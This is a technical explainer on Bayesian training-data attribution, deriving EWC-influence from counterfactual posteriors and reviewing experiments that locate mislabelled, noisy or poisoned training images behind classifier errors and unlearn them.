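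$$p(F \mid D\setminus C) = \frac{1}{Z_C}\int \frac{p(F\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)}{p(C\mid\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

By Bayes' rule, $p(F\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D) = p(F\mid D)\,p(\theta\mid D,F)$. The last factor is the posterior after adding the failures, with their correct answers, to the training data. Substituting it and taking logarithms leaves

$$r(C) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D,F}\!\left[\frac{1}{p(C\mid\theta)}\right] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\!\left[\frac{1}{p(C\mid\theta)}\right].$$

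Neither posterior in this formula depends on $C$. Once both are available, scoring a group only requires its likelihood under each.

As an example, take the model of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a noise variance of 1 and a flat prior. The posterior for $\theta$ is then a bell curve centred on the mean of the data, with a variance of one over the number of values. With the four training values, its mean is 4 and its variance is 0.25. Adding the failure, a test value of 2, changes the mean to 3.6 and the variance to 0.2. From these two curves, the formula gives $r = +1.57$ for the value 10, $-0.47$ for 3, $-1.10$ for 2 and $-1.81$ for 1. Refitting the posterior without each value in turn gives the same four results.

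### Learn the failures, then check the training data

The formula scores each training example by how much less likely its label becomes after we teach the model the correct labels for its failures. This reverses the more obvious procedure of removing each training example and checking the failures. Suppose we teach the digit classifier that the forty misread images are 7s. If some training images of slanted 7s are labeled 1, those labels become less likely and the images get positive scores. Slanted 7s with the correct label become more likely and get negative scores.

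For a single example the reversal is exact. The expectation of $1/p(z\mid\theta)$ under the original posterior equals one over the probability that the rest of the data give to $z$, so

$$r(z) = \log p(z \mid D\setminus z) - \log p(z \mid D\setminus z, F).$$

Adding $z$ to the training data lowers the log-density of the failure set by exactly as much as adding the failure set would lower the log-density of $z$. Given the values 1, 2 and 3, the value 10 has a log-density of −25.06. Adding the failure lowers this to −26.63, a fall of 1.57, which matches the score above.

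Gradients have the same symmetry. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models change as they keep learning, the effect of one small training step on example $u$ on the log-probability of example $o$ is approximately

$$\eta\;\nabla\log p(o)^\top\,\nabla\log p(u),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Swapping $u$ and $o$ leaves the product unchanged.

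*The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) uses this reversal without the Bayesian derivation, mainly to save computation. There are usually far fewer test examples than training examples, so the method computes gradients only for the test examples and runs just a forward pass on the training examples. In a test on CIFAR-10, it found every case of data leakage, while influence functions found 30%. Leaked images are probably easier to find than the causes of an error, since learning a test image should strongly affect the model's output on a copy of it in the training set.

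Learning the failures can also damage the model. Ren and colleagues measure the strength of an update by the squared distance between the correct answer and the predicted probabilities. With two labels, this distance is 0.02 when the classifier gives the correct label of a 7 a probability of 0.9, and 1.62 when it misreads the 7 and gives the correct label a probability of 0.1. They prove that a distance well above 1 implies a strong push against at least one wrong answer, and they link such updates to sudden forgetting. A failure set consists largely of examples like the misread 7. If nothing else constrained the parameters, many good training examples would become less likely too, and their scores would have little to do with the failures. The update therefore has to approximate $p(\theta\mid D,F)$, which still includes the old data, rather than just fit $F$.

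### Why expectations of 1/p are unstable

The natural way to compute the two expectations is to draw many parameter settings from each posterior and average $1/p(C\mid\theta)$. Statisticians have long used such averages to delete cases from a Bayesian analysis. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) traces the method to Gelfand, Dey and Chang (1992), who used it to predict each observation from all the others. The method is a form of *importance sampling*, which reweights draws from one distribution to stand in for draws from another.

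Importance sampling works badly when few of the available draws reach the settings that matter. The full posterior tends to be narrower than the posterior without an example, so some weights can be very large. The problem is worst for the examples that moved the posterior most, which are also the ones that most need accurate scores. In the four-number model, removing 10 moves the centre of the posterior from 4 to 2. The original posterior has a standard deviation of 0.5, so only about one draw in 32,000 falls below 2. Estimating the expectation to within 10% would take about 2.8 trillion independent draws, compared with about a hundred when the value removed is 3.

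*On the variability of case-deletion importance sampling weights* (Peruggia, 1997) derives the conditions under which the weights have finite variance in a Bayesian linear model. In two real datasets, the conditions failed for some observations, and their estimates were highly unreliable. *Case-deletion importance sampling estimators* (Epifani, MacEachern and Peruggia, 2008) extends the analysis to groups and to other models. Roughly, the variance is finite if the sample is large enough, the deleted examples have low leverage and the model's errors on them are not too big. For a single example, the leverage must be below one half.

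These conditions can fail even in the four-number model. If the noise variance is also unknown, with the usual flat prior on its logarithm, the weights for the value 10 have infinite variance, while those for 1, 2 and 3 do not. The leverage of 10 is only a quarter, but its error of 6 is too large. The conditions fail more easily for groups. Even when the noise variance is known, deleting any two of the four values raises the leverage to one half, which makes the variance of the weights infinite.

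This problem is likely to be worse in large models. In a linear model with more than half as many parameters as examples, the average leverage exceeds one half, so some examples must have weights with infinite variance. Neural networks are not linear, but they often have far more parameters than training examples.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) includes a test in which the plain importance sampling estimate still made large jumps after 100,000 draws, although both distributions were ordinary exponentials. Partial remedies adjust the largest weights. Capping them stabilises the average but biases it, while Pareto smoothing fits a curve to them and replaces them with the values that the curve predicts. Vehtari and colleagues consider the result unreliable when the curve's shape parameter, $\hat k$, exceeds 0.7. For an observation that fails this check,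 they advise sampling from the posterior without that observation, which takes about as much work as fitting the original model. This is practical for a handful of observations, but it is the computation that the rearrangement was supposed to avoid.

### The first-order score

Tanno and colleagues avoid averaging $1/p$ by averaging $\log p$ instead. For a distribution $g$ over the parameters, define

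$$K(\varepsilon) = \log \mathbb{E}_{g}\!\left[e^{-\varepsilon \log p(C\mid\theta)}\right].$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$ this is the logarithm of the expectation of $1/p(C\mid\theta)$, the quantity we want. At $\varepsilon = 0$ it is zero, and its slope there is $-\mathbb{E}_g[\log p(C\mid\theta)]$. Extending the slope from 0 to 1 for both posteriors, and subtracting, gives

$$\hat r(C) = \sum_{z\in C}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}[\log p(z\mid\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D,F}[\log p(z\mid\theta)]\Big).$$

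Each example now has its own score, which is how much its average log-likelihood falls once the model has learned the failures. The $K$ highest-scoring examples form the group of $K$ with the highest total, so we don't need to search through groups.

If we take logarithms before averaging, we can estimate the average well from a modest number of draws, because $\log p$ varies much less than $1/p$. As $\theta$ goes from 3 to 5, which covers most of the posterior, $1/p$ for the value 10 changes by a factor of about 160,000, while $\log p$ changes by 12.

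The price is an approximation error, since $\varepsilon$ goes all the way from 0 to 1. An expansion that Vehtari and colleagues use to compare ways of estimating predictive accuracy supplies the next term:

$$r(z) \approx \hat r(z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathrm{Var}_{\theta\mid D}[\log p(z\mid\theta)] - \mathrm{Var}_{\theta\mid D,F}[\log p(z\mid\theta)]\Big).$$

For the four numbers, the scores are:

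| Value removed | Exact $r$ | First-order score | With the variance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.57 | +2.46 | +2.05 |
| 3 | −0.47 | −0.35 | −0.44 |
| 2 | −1.10 | −0.75 | −0.99 |
| 1 | −1.81 | −1.15 | −1.60 |

The first-order score has the right signs and order, but it overestimates the harm of 10 and underestimates the benefit of the other values, as the influence function did in the same example. Adding the variance term removes nearly half of the error for 10 and roughly 70% of it for the other values.

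The variance can also show when to distrust the expansion. In experiments by Vehtari and colleagues, a related approximation seemed unreliable once the variance of any observation's log-likelihood exceeded 0.4. Under the original posterior, that variance is 0.28 for the value 3 and 9.0 for the value 10. Adding higher-order terms is not an easy fix, because estimates of them from a limited number of draws are noisy.

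Adding up single scores also misses interactions. The exact $r$ for removing both 1 and 2 is −5.24, but their first-order scores total only −1.89. *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (2024) addresses the related problem of finding the small group of data points whose removal would most change a conclusion drawn from posterior samples. Its approximation is accurate in simple models such as linear regression but gives mixed results in hierarchical models, which have parameters for groups as well as for the whole population. The paper also uses a version of the bootstrap (repeated resampling) to show how much of a result could be sampling noise, which is a useful check on any score computed from a limited number of draws.

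### Influence functions as a special case

No one can compute either posterior exactly for a neural network. The crudest approximation puts all the probability on one point, at $\hat\theta$ before the model learns the failures and at $\hat\theta_{+F}$ afterwards. The score then becomes an ordinary difference between two models:

$$\tilde r(z) = \log p(z\mid\hat\theta) - \log p(z\mid\hat\theta_{+F}).$$

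To recover the influence function, Tanno and colleagues reach the second point by a single step of *natural gradient ascent*:

$$\hat\theta_{+F} \approx \hat\theta + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\,\nabla\log p(F\mid\hat\theta).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the step size and $\Phi$ is the *Fisher information matrix*, which averages the products of log-likelihood gradients and stands in for the Hessian. Ordinary gradient ascent would follow the gradient itself. Multiplying by $\Phi^{-1}$ makes the step longer in directions that matter little to the training data. If we also treat $\log p(z\mid\theta)$ as a straight line between the two points, the score is

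$$\tilde r(z) \approx -\gamma\;\nabla\log p(F\mid\hat\theta)^\top\,\Phi^{-1}\,\nabla\log p(z\mid\hat\theta).$$

With $\gamma = 1/n$, this is the harm score from the earlier derivation, with $\Phi$ in place of $H$. Tanno and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$ to match Koh and Liang's formula, which gives the rate of change per unit of weight. The choice of $\gamma$ rescales every score equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

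In the four-number model, where $\Phi = 1$, the step goes from 4 to 3.5. The straight-line score for 10 is then +3, which matches the influence estimate found earlier. Comparing the two log-likelihoods directly would give +3.13. Influence functions are therefore a special case of the first-order score, simplified to use point estimates, a single step and a straight line.

*The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also derives measures of sensitivity to training data from Bayesian principles. Its equation unifies several existing measures and extends them to many models and training algorithms. Such results explain where influence functions come from, but the influence-function formula still uses only the trained parameters and their local curvature.

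### Replacing one step with full optimisation

A single step uses the failures' gradient at $\hat\theta$, although that gradient changes as soon as the parameters move. Tanno and colleagues instead search for the most probable parameters given both the training data and the failures. Bayes' rule splits the function to maximise into two parts:

$$\log p(\theta\mid D,F) = \log p(F\mid\theta) + \log p(\theta\mid D) + \text{constant}.$$

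The first part is easy to compute. For the second they use a *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the log-posterior with a quadratic curve around its peak. Treating $\hat\theta$ as the peak gives the objective of elastic weight consolidation (EWC):

$$\hat\theta_{+F} = \arg\max_\theta\; \log p(F\mid\theta) - \frac{n}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Phi\,(\theta-\hat\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2.$$

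The first term rewards correct answers on the failures. The second penalises changes to parameters that matter to the training data, in proportion to the number of examples $n$. The third comes from the prior and acts like damping, though $\lambda$ is zero in the experiments. Kirkpatrick and colleagues developed EWC in 2017 to let a network learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The harm score here, *EWC-influence*, measures the forgetting that remains despite the penalty, as the fall in each training example's log-likelihood from $\hat\theta$ to $\hat\theta_{+F}$.

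Setting the gradient of the objective to zero, with $\lambda = 0$, shows how it relates to the influence function:

$$\theta = \hat\theta + \frac{1}{n}\,\Phi^{-1}\,\nabla\log p(F\mid\theta).$$

The unknown $\theta$ appears on both sides because the gradient is now that of the new model. Applying the right-hand side once, starting from $\hat\theta$, gives the influence function's step. In the four-number model, repeated applications give 3.5, 3.625 and 3.594, converging to 3.6, the mean of all five values. The EWC-influence scores are then +2.48 for 10, −0.32 for 3, −0.72 for 2 and −1.12 for 1. These are within 0.03 of the first-order scores that use the whole posteriors.

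The computation is also simpler. EWC uses $\Phi$ only as a penalty, so it never has to invert it. With a diagonal $\Phi$, the training data require one round of gradients, which can be reused for later failure sets. Each new failure set then needs a short training run on the failures and one forward pass over the training data. An influence function would need a gradient for every training example and an inverse-Hessian-vector product.

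Full optimisation can find an example that influence functions miss. In the two-parameter model from earlier, example B's wrong target causes the error, but the influence function gives B a score of zero. Training the model on the failure, input $(1,0)$ with target 1, using the EWC penalty with the full matrix $\Phi$ and a noise variance of 1, moves the parameters from $(2, 0)$ to $(1.5, 0.5)$. The prediction for A stays at 2, but the prediction for B falls to 1.5, so B's log-likelihood drops by 0.125. A therefore scores 0 and B scores +0.125. The influence function misses B because it extrapolates from the slope of B's log-likelihood at $\hat\theta$, which is zero, whereas EWC-influence measures the actual change.

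Tanno and colleagues stop the optimisation early, once performance on a held-out tenth of the failures no longer improves. This prevents overfitting but also means that $\hat\theta_{+F}$ is not the optimum in the formula. The stopping point, like damping, affects how far the parameters move.

### What happens with many failures

Tanno and colleagues argue that EWC-influence is more accurate than the influence function because it uses the optimum instead of one step towards it. This is plausible if the target is $r$. But $r$ treats a failure set differently than the total loss does, and the difference grows with the number of failures.

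Suppose that the failure set contains forty test values of 2 instead of one. A single natural-gradient step now moves the parameter from 4 to −16, far past the failures, while the EWC optimum is 2.18. The scores are:

| Value removed | Fall in total loss after retraining | Influence function | EWC-influence | Exact $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +80 | +120 | +12.6 | +7.1 |
| 3 | −28.9 | −20 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
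| 2 | −62.2 | −40 | −2.0 | −2.8 |
| 1 | −100 | −60 | −3.8 | −5.4 |

EWC-influence is much closer to $r$, and the influence function is much closer to the effect of retraining. All four columns rank the values in the same order, but they measure different things. The total loss counts each failure separately, with the model fixed. The probability $p(F\mid D)$ is the joint probability of all forty answers, which amounts to predicting each failure from the training data and the failures before it. After a few 2s, the model already assigns a higher probability to another 2, so the later failures add little to the score.

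This can reverse the sign of a score. Changing the training values 3 and 10 to 3.5 and 9.5 leaves the mean at 4. Deleting 3.5 would then raise the mean to 4.17, further from 2, and increase the total loss on the forty failures by 13.9. So 3.5 is a helpful value, and the influence function correctly gives it a negative score. EWC-influence gives it +0.74 because the parameter has moved past 3.5 to 2.18. Exact $r$ is also positive, at +0.59, because a posterior based on fewer values is wider and adapts faster to the run of 2s. With only one failure, both scores are negative.

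The sign matters because the published algorithm treats every example with a positive score as a cause of the failures. One remedy is to divide $\log p(F\mid\theta)$ by the number of failures before optimising. In this example the parameter then moves only to 3.6, and the score for 3.5 is negative again. Early stopping also limits the movement, though less predictably.

### How Bayesian is EWC-influence?

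The first-order score averages each log-likelihood over two parameter distributions. EWC-influence has a Bayesian derivation, but it evaluates each log-likelihood at just two parameter settings, so its score compares two ordinary models and doesn't include uncertainty about the parameters. The variance term in the expansion of $r$ also disappears, since a single point has no variance. Uncertainty affects only the update, where the Fisher matrix describes how tightly the training data constrain each parameter.

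*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* scores a group of examples by how much the model's uncertainty about a test prediction would grow without them. A point estimate has no such uncertainty, so the paper approximates the network with a Gaussian process based on the network's gradients. In this setting, however, the uncertainty depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. Removing any one of the four numbers raises the posterior variance from 1/4 to 1/3, so all four, including 10, get the same score of 0.14. Comparing likelihoods at two points is therefore more useful for finding mislabelled examples.

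The diagonal Fisher matrix is a more serious compromise. Tanno and colleagues drop the off-diagonal entries to save memory, as the original version of EWC did, but those entries record how a change in one parameter can compensate for a change in another. In the two-parameter model, the full matrix let the second parameter rise as the first fell, which protected the prediction for A. With the diagonal alone, the second parameter stays at 0, the first falls to 1.67, and the predictions for A and B both become 1.67. Both examples get a score of +0.056, so the correct example looks as harmful as the wrong one. Real networks have many parameters that can compensate for each other, so some of the blame in an EWC-influence ranking may come from this approximation.

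The scores also depend on how the Fisher matrix is estimated. Tanno and colleagues call theirs the *empirical Fisher*, which usually means that the gradients are computed with the actual training labels, whereas EK-FAC samples labels from the model's predictions. In the four-number model, using the actual labels gives a Fisher of 12.5 instead of 1, mostly because of the large error on the value 10. The parameter then moves only to 3.96, and the scores shrink about tenfold. In the two-parameter model, the trained parameters fit both examples perfectly, so the Fisher computed with actual labels is zero and there is no penalty. A network that has memorised its training data would likewise have almost no protection against forgetting, so early stopping would have to limit the update.

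Finally, the Laplace approximation describes the posterior only near $\hat\theta$. A neural network's real posterior has many peaks, and another training run could end near a different one. A local approximation suits someone who wants to repair a particular model, as Tanno and colleagues do, but the scores cannot show whether an example would cause the same failures in the next training run. Their general formula allows wider approximations, such as a full Laplace approximation or variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior by optimisation. Either would make the scores account for the spread of the parameters near $\hat\theta$, but a single bell curve would still miss the other peaks.

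## Does the counterfactual-posterior method find faulty examples and repair the model?

To test EWC-influence, Tanno and colleagues planted faults in training data, trained image classifiers on it, and used the classifiers' errors to look for the faults. They also tested a procedure that makes the trained model forget the examples with the highest harm scores. EWC-influence did well at choosing examples to remove, but the examples most worth removing were often not the ones with the planted faults.

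### The set-up

The experiments used a small network with four convolutional layers, trained on only 3,000 MNIST images to make the task harder, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The test images that a model misclassified formed its *failure set*, and the rest formed the *remaining set*. Half of the failures were *query* failures, used to score the training examples. The other half were *holdout* failures, used to test whether a repair also fixed similar errors that were not used for scoring. Results are averages over five runs.

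Tanno and colleagues tested each ranking by removing the top-ranked training examples, fine-tuning the model on the rest, and measuring its accuracy separately on the failures and the remaining test set. By definition, the original model scores 0% on the failures and 100% on the remaining set. Changes in its predictions can therefore only raise the first figure or lower the second. Even further training on unchanged data could look like a partial repair, so comparison with random removal is essential. In the first experiment, every method fixed more failures than random removal did.

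The paper compares EWC-influence with three other methods. Two are versions of the ordinary influence function, which the paper calls *linear influence*. One computes the inverse-Hessian-vector product with LiSSA, and the other with gradient descent. The third method is *SGD-influence*, from *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019).

SGD-influence compares two training runs with the same initial parameters and the same batches, except that the second run skips one example whenever it comes up. To estimate the difference without a second run, the method saves the model after every training step and then works backward. It starts with $u$, the gradient of the failure loss at the final parameters. At each step $t$, it adds

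$$\frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\; u^\top \nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

to the estimated leave-one-out effect of every example $z$ in that step's batch $S_t$, and then replaces $u$ with $u - \eta_t H_t u$. One backward pass scores the whole training set. For plain SGD this is the same derivative that MAGIC computes, although Hara and colleagues had to store far more models to get it.

Hara and colleagues checked their estimates on training sets of 200 examples, which are small enough to retrain the model without each example in turn. For a small neural network on census data, the rank agreement with the true effects (Kendall's tau, where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.75, compared with 0.54 for Koh and Liang's method. On images of 1s and 7s, the values were 0.45 and 0.27.

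SGD-influence may have performed worse than it could have in the later comparison, because Tanno and colleagues trained their classifiers with Adam and the SGD-influence formula describes plain SGD. Deng and colleagues found that a similar mismatch with AdamW made estimates less accurate.

### Flipped labels

In the first experiment, Tanno and colleagues flipped training labels at random between classes that look alike, such as 1 and 7, or cats and dogs. The classifiers' errors then clustered in those classes. They then went through the training images from the highest harm score down, counting the wrong labels. EWC-influence found more of them early on than any other method and came closest to the *oracle*, an ideal ranking that lists every wrong label first. The images at the top of its ranking had wrong labels, and the 16 at the bottom were correctly labelled images of the same classes.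 One would expect this from a method that first learns the correct answers to the failures.

Removing the images that EWC-influence ranked highest also fixed the most failures, without hurting accuracy on the remaining set. On MNIST, after about 1,000 removals, every method fixed more failures than removing exactly the mislabeled images did. Tanno and colleagues infer that the data contained harmful examples besides the planted ones.

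That may be right, but 1,000 images are a third of this training set. Deleting so many, in an order chosen to favour the failures, could shift the boundary between two classes so that the failures are classified correctly, even if most of the deleted images were sound. Removing 1s that look a little like 7s, for example, makes a classifier more likely to label an image "7".

### Noisy images

The second experiment added random noise to 30% of the training images in four of the ten classes (1, 6, 7 and 9 in MNIST; planes, birds, cats and dogs in CIFAR-10), or about 12% of all training images. The labels were unchanged. The query failures came from the same four classes.

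Few of the noisy images ranked among EWC-influence's top 1,000 for MNIST or top 20,000 for CIFAR-10. Yet removing its top-ranked images fixed more holdout failures than removing those ranked highest by any competing method, with about the same accuracy on the remaining set. Removing all the noisy images and retraining fixed few failures.

The scoring rule explains why the noisy images ranked low. A noisy 7 is still labeled 7. Once the model has learned that the misread test images are 7s, it is likely to assign that label a higher probability, which gives the noisy image a negative harm score. EWC-influence measures how much an example conflicts with the corrected failures, and a badly damaged image may not conflict with them.

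The top-ranked images came from the six undamaged classes. Many were ambiguous, such as misshapen digits and close-ups of vehicles. One was a labelling error in the original MNIST data, a 3 labelled as a 5. Tanno and colleagues suggest that the noise had left too few clean images in the damaged classes, and that deleting images from the other classes restored the balance.

The six undamaged classes have about 1,800 of the 3,000 MNIST images. Noise spoiled 30% of the images in each of the other four classes, so deleting 30% of the images in the undamaged classes, about 540, would roughly restore the original balance. If most of the 1,000 deleted images came from the undamaged classes, the deletions went well past balance and tilted the classifier toward the damaged classes. All the failures being scored belonged to the damaged classes, so this tilt would fix many of them even if no faulty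 images were removed.

Hara and colleagues also found that odd-looking images were not necessarily harmful. An autoencoder, a network that flags images it cannot reconstruct well, tended to select images with noisy or vivid backgrounds, and removing them did not improve the classifier. SGD-influence selected less striking images with confusing shapes or backgrounds, and removing those reduced test errors.

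### Poisoned images

For the third experiment, Tanno and colleagues trained separate "victim" classifiers on clean data and used them to craft *adversarial* images with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the victim's loss. They labeled each altered image with the victim's prediction, so an image that looks like a 7 to a person might enter the training set as a 1. As before, they corrupted 30% of the images in four classes.

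Most of the methods found the poisoned images better than random inspection did. The poison was also more harmful than the noise, and removing all of it fixed a substantial share of the holdout failures. Removing the images that most methods ranked highest still helped much more than removing the poison. Removing EWC-influence's top-ranked images gave the highest accuracy on the failures.

### Planted faults as an answer key

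Tests of these methods plant faults because nobody knows the true causes of a real model's errors, but the noise experiment shows that a planted fault need not cause the failures. On noisy images, EWC-influence recovered fewer planted faults than random inspection would have, yet the examples it chose led to the best repair. Flipped labels make a better test because they directly teach the model the errors it later makes, but even there, other examples mattered.

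Backdoor attacks come closer to providing a known set of responsible examples, because the attacker plants the training images that cause the error. In one such attack, BadNet, the attacker adds a small patch to the corner of some training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained model then assigns any image with the patch to that class.

Even then, the share of planted images that a method finds is a poor measure of repair. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Goel and colleagues in which retraining without a random half of the BadNet images failed to remove the attack, while retraining without all of them succeeded. A method could therefore find half the poisoned images and leave the attack working. Measuring the model's failures after removal avoids this problem, and Tanno and colleagues were right to do so as well as count the recovered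 faults.

### Run times and small failure sets

EWC-influence was also fast. These are the total times in seconds to score the training data on a single Tesla K80 GPU:

| Method | Flipped labels, MNIST | Flipped labels, CIFAR-10 | Noise, CIFAR-10 | Poison, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC-influence | 9.8 | 496 | 528 | 529 |
| Linear influence, gradient descent | 11.2 | 996 | 978 | 984 |
| Linear influence, LiSSA | 16.4 | 1,322 | 1,141 | 1,312 |
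| SGD-influence | 185 | 8,301 | 8,286 | 7,804 |

On CIFAR-10, EWC-influence took about half as long as the faster version of linear influence. On MNIST the two took similar amounts of time, and in the poisoning experiment linear influence with gradient descent was faster (10.0 seconds versus 14.5).

The saving on the larger model probably comes from scoring the training examples with predictions instead of gradients. For one vision transformer, *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* reports that computing a gradient took up to 10.9 times as long as a prediction and used 5.4 times as much memory. SGD-influence is slow because it retraces the training steps. Hara and colleagues found that retracing only the last of 20 passes through the data worked about as well, so this competing method has a faster version.

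Someone debugging a real model may have only a few failures to work with, so Tanno and colleagues repeated the flipped-label experiment with smaller query sets, down to 5% of the original size, or about 20 images on MNIST. This time they removed every training example that a method classed as harmful. EWC-influence still had the best precision and recall in finding wrong labels and fixed the most holdout failures. With 20 failures, all the methods did better on MNIST than removing exactly the mislabeled examples.

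The small query sets hurt accuracy on the remaining set most. Accuracy fell more steeply for EWC-influence than for the other methods, but it stayed at least as high as theirs. Early stopping may be part of the reason, because it relies on a held-out tenth of the failures. With 20 failures, that is only two images, too few to detect overfitting reliably.

### Deletion as unlearning

After identifying a group $C$ of harmful examples, one can remove their effect from the model by fine-tuning on the rest of the data. The Bayesian alternative starts from the counterfactual posterior, which is proportional to $p(\theta\mid D)/p(C\mid\theta)$.

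Deleting data thus becomes a learning task in reverse, in which the model must fit $C$ worse while staying plausible given everything else it has learned. Approximating $\log p(\theta\mid D)$ with a quadratic curve around $\hat\theta$, as in EWC-influence, gives *EWC-deletion*:

$$\hat\theta_{-C} = \arg\max_\theta\; -\log p(C\mid\theta) - \frac{n}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Phi\,(\theta-\hat\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2.$$

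The objective differs from the one for EWC-influence only in its first term, which rewards a worse fit to $C$ instead of a better fit to the failures.

Tanno and colleagues compared this with *Newton update removal*, a method that Guo and colleagues published in 2019. In their notation, it takes a single step:

$$\hat\theta_{-C} \approx \hat\theta - \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\,\nabla\log p(C\mid\hat\theta).$$

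EWC-deletion optimises fully, as EWC-influence does, while the other deletion method takes a single step, as the influence function does. In the model of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, deleting the 10 should move the parameter from 4 to 2. With $\gamma = 1/n$, the single step reaches 2.5. EWC-deletion reaches 2, because the posterior in this model is exactly a bell curve.

The result depends on $\Phi$. With the Fisher value of 12.5 computed from the actual training values, EWC-deletion moves the parameter only to 3.88, so most of the effect of the 10 remains. In practice, users can compensate by adjusting the penalty strength. Tanno and colleagues varied the coefficient of the quadratic term between 20 and 100, while the formula gives $n/2$, or 1,500 for their MNIST model. If their code averaged the loss over the deleted examples instead of summing it, the matching value would be only about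 3. Either way, they tuned the amount of forgetting rather than deriving it from Bayes' rule.

They also stopped both deletion methods early, based on accuracy on the query failures. Because they used the query failures to help choose both which examples to delete and when to stop, the holdout failures are a fairer test.

Finding a harmful example does not guarantee that deletion will undo its effect. In the two-parameter model from earlier, example B has a wrong target, and EWC-influence correctly gives it a positive harm score. But the trained model at $(2,0)$ fits B perfectly, so the gradient of B's log-likelihood is zero there and the Newton update leaves the parameters unchanged. EWC-deletion also stays at $(2,0)$, because no direction away from it improves the objective. Fine-tuning on the rest of the data starts from the trained model and does not help either, so only retraining from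 the original starting point corrects the error.

### The price of a repair

Tanno and colleagues compared the deletion methods on the classifiers trained with flipped labels, deleting the 15% of training examples with the highest EWC-influence scores. Stronger deletion fixes more failures but breaks more correct predictions, so they tried a range of strengths for each method. They used fine-tuning on the remaining data as an upper bound.

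On MNIST, EWC-deletion had a considerably better trade-off than the Newton update and came much closer to fine-tuning. Results were mixed on CIFAR-10, where EWC-deletion's best accuracy on the failures was 5% higher than the Newton update's, but its best accuracy on the remaining set was lower by less than 1%.

These percentages refer to groups of different sizes. If a CIFAR-10 classifier gets 8,000 of 10,000 test images right, 5% of the failures is 100 images and 1% of the remaining set is 80, so EWC-deletion's advantage could nearly disappear in the overall accuracy. It is still worth having if the failures are the more harmful errors.

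A simpler repair is to ignore the training data and fine-tune the model on the failures, with their correct answers. Tanno and colleagues tried this with a penalty on the squared distance from the original parameters. Fine-tuning this way fixed more holdout failures than removing harmful examples and fine-tuning on the rest, but accuracy on the remaining set was 6% worse on MNIST and 21% worse on CIFAR-10. The MNIST models misclassified roughly 800 test images, so a 6% loss on the other 9,200 means about 550 new errors. For the imagined CIFAR-10 classifier, a 21% loss would mean 1,680 new errors, compared with 2,000 original failures.

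Combining the two approaches gave the best trade-off, though Tanno and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. The paper does not test whether the model that EWC-influence trains on the failures to compute its scores could itself serve as the repair. Using that model would require no extra training, and its Fisher penalty might make it forget less than a model trained with an equal penalty on every parameter.

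### Useful information in harmful examples

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Retaining Beneficial Information from Detrimental Data for Neural Network Repair* that the examples identified as causes of failure may contain both beneficial and detrimental information. Deleting these examples discards everything the model learned from them, which can hurt the model, so they aim to keep the beneficial information during the repair.

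Example B in the two-parameter model is of this kind. Deleting it leaves nothing in the training set to determine the right prediction for its input, $(1,0)$. If one instead corrects its target from 2 to 1, only the parameters $(1,1)$ fit both examples, and ordinary further training from $(2,0)$ will reach them. B's input is useful even though its original target was wrong, just as a model can still learn from a mislabelled cat photograph once someone corrects the label.

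The concern is greater when the list of suspects includes sound examples, as it almost certainly will if the method deletes 15% of the training data or everything with a positive score. Li and colleagues compared several ways of unlearning suspected poison. SCRUB, which increases the loss on the suspects, worked when the list was reasonably accurate, but the model's accuracy dropped sharply when the list included many clean images. Retraining from scratch was surprisingly robust to such mistakes, probably because it only loses the benefit of a clean image, whereas increasing the loss on that image teaches the model to get it wrong. The comparison did not include EWC-deletion, but that method also increases the loss on the suspects, with only the penalty to limit the damage.

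### How far the evidence goes

These experiments used small images, synthetic faults and one type of network per dataset. Tanno and colleagues also judged the rankings mainly by fine-tuning the existing model, which suits their aim of repairing a particular model but does not show how a new model trained without the deleted examples would behave. The cleaning experiments by Hara and colleagues have a similar weakness, because in their main test they trained on all the data for 19 passes and left out the suspect images only in the twentieth.

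*The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* uses fresh retraining to test the reversal behind EWC-influence, which is to train on the failures and then check the training data. For logistic regression, the paper compares how removing a training example affects a test example with how adding that test example to the training set affects the training example. It focuses on the test examples with the highest loss, as a debugger would. Across three image datasets, the correlations between the two effects ranged from 0.97 to almost 1.

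The effects of single examples were too noisy to measure in a convolutional network, so the paper used 30 groups of training examples, with between 0% and 100% of the labels wrong in each group. The correlations were between 0.86 and 0.98. This is good evidence for the reversal, although groups that differ so much in quality are easy to rank. The experiment doesn't test the EWC approximation, because the models in both directions came from full training runs.

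The most demanding test of a closely related method comes from image generation. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), who cite Tanno and colleagues as an inspiration, looked for the training images responsible for a picture that a model had generated. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, they made the model unlearn the picture, using the EWC penalty with a diagonal Fisher matrix to preserve the rest of what it had learned, and then found the training images whose loss had risen most. To check the results, they removed the top-ranked images from a training set of about 100,000 and trained a new model from scratch for each generated picture and each method. Their method identified influential images better than earlier methods, including those based on influence functions.

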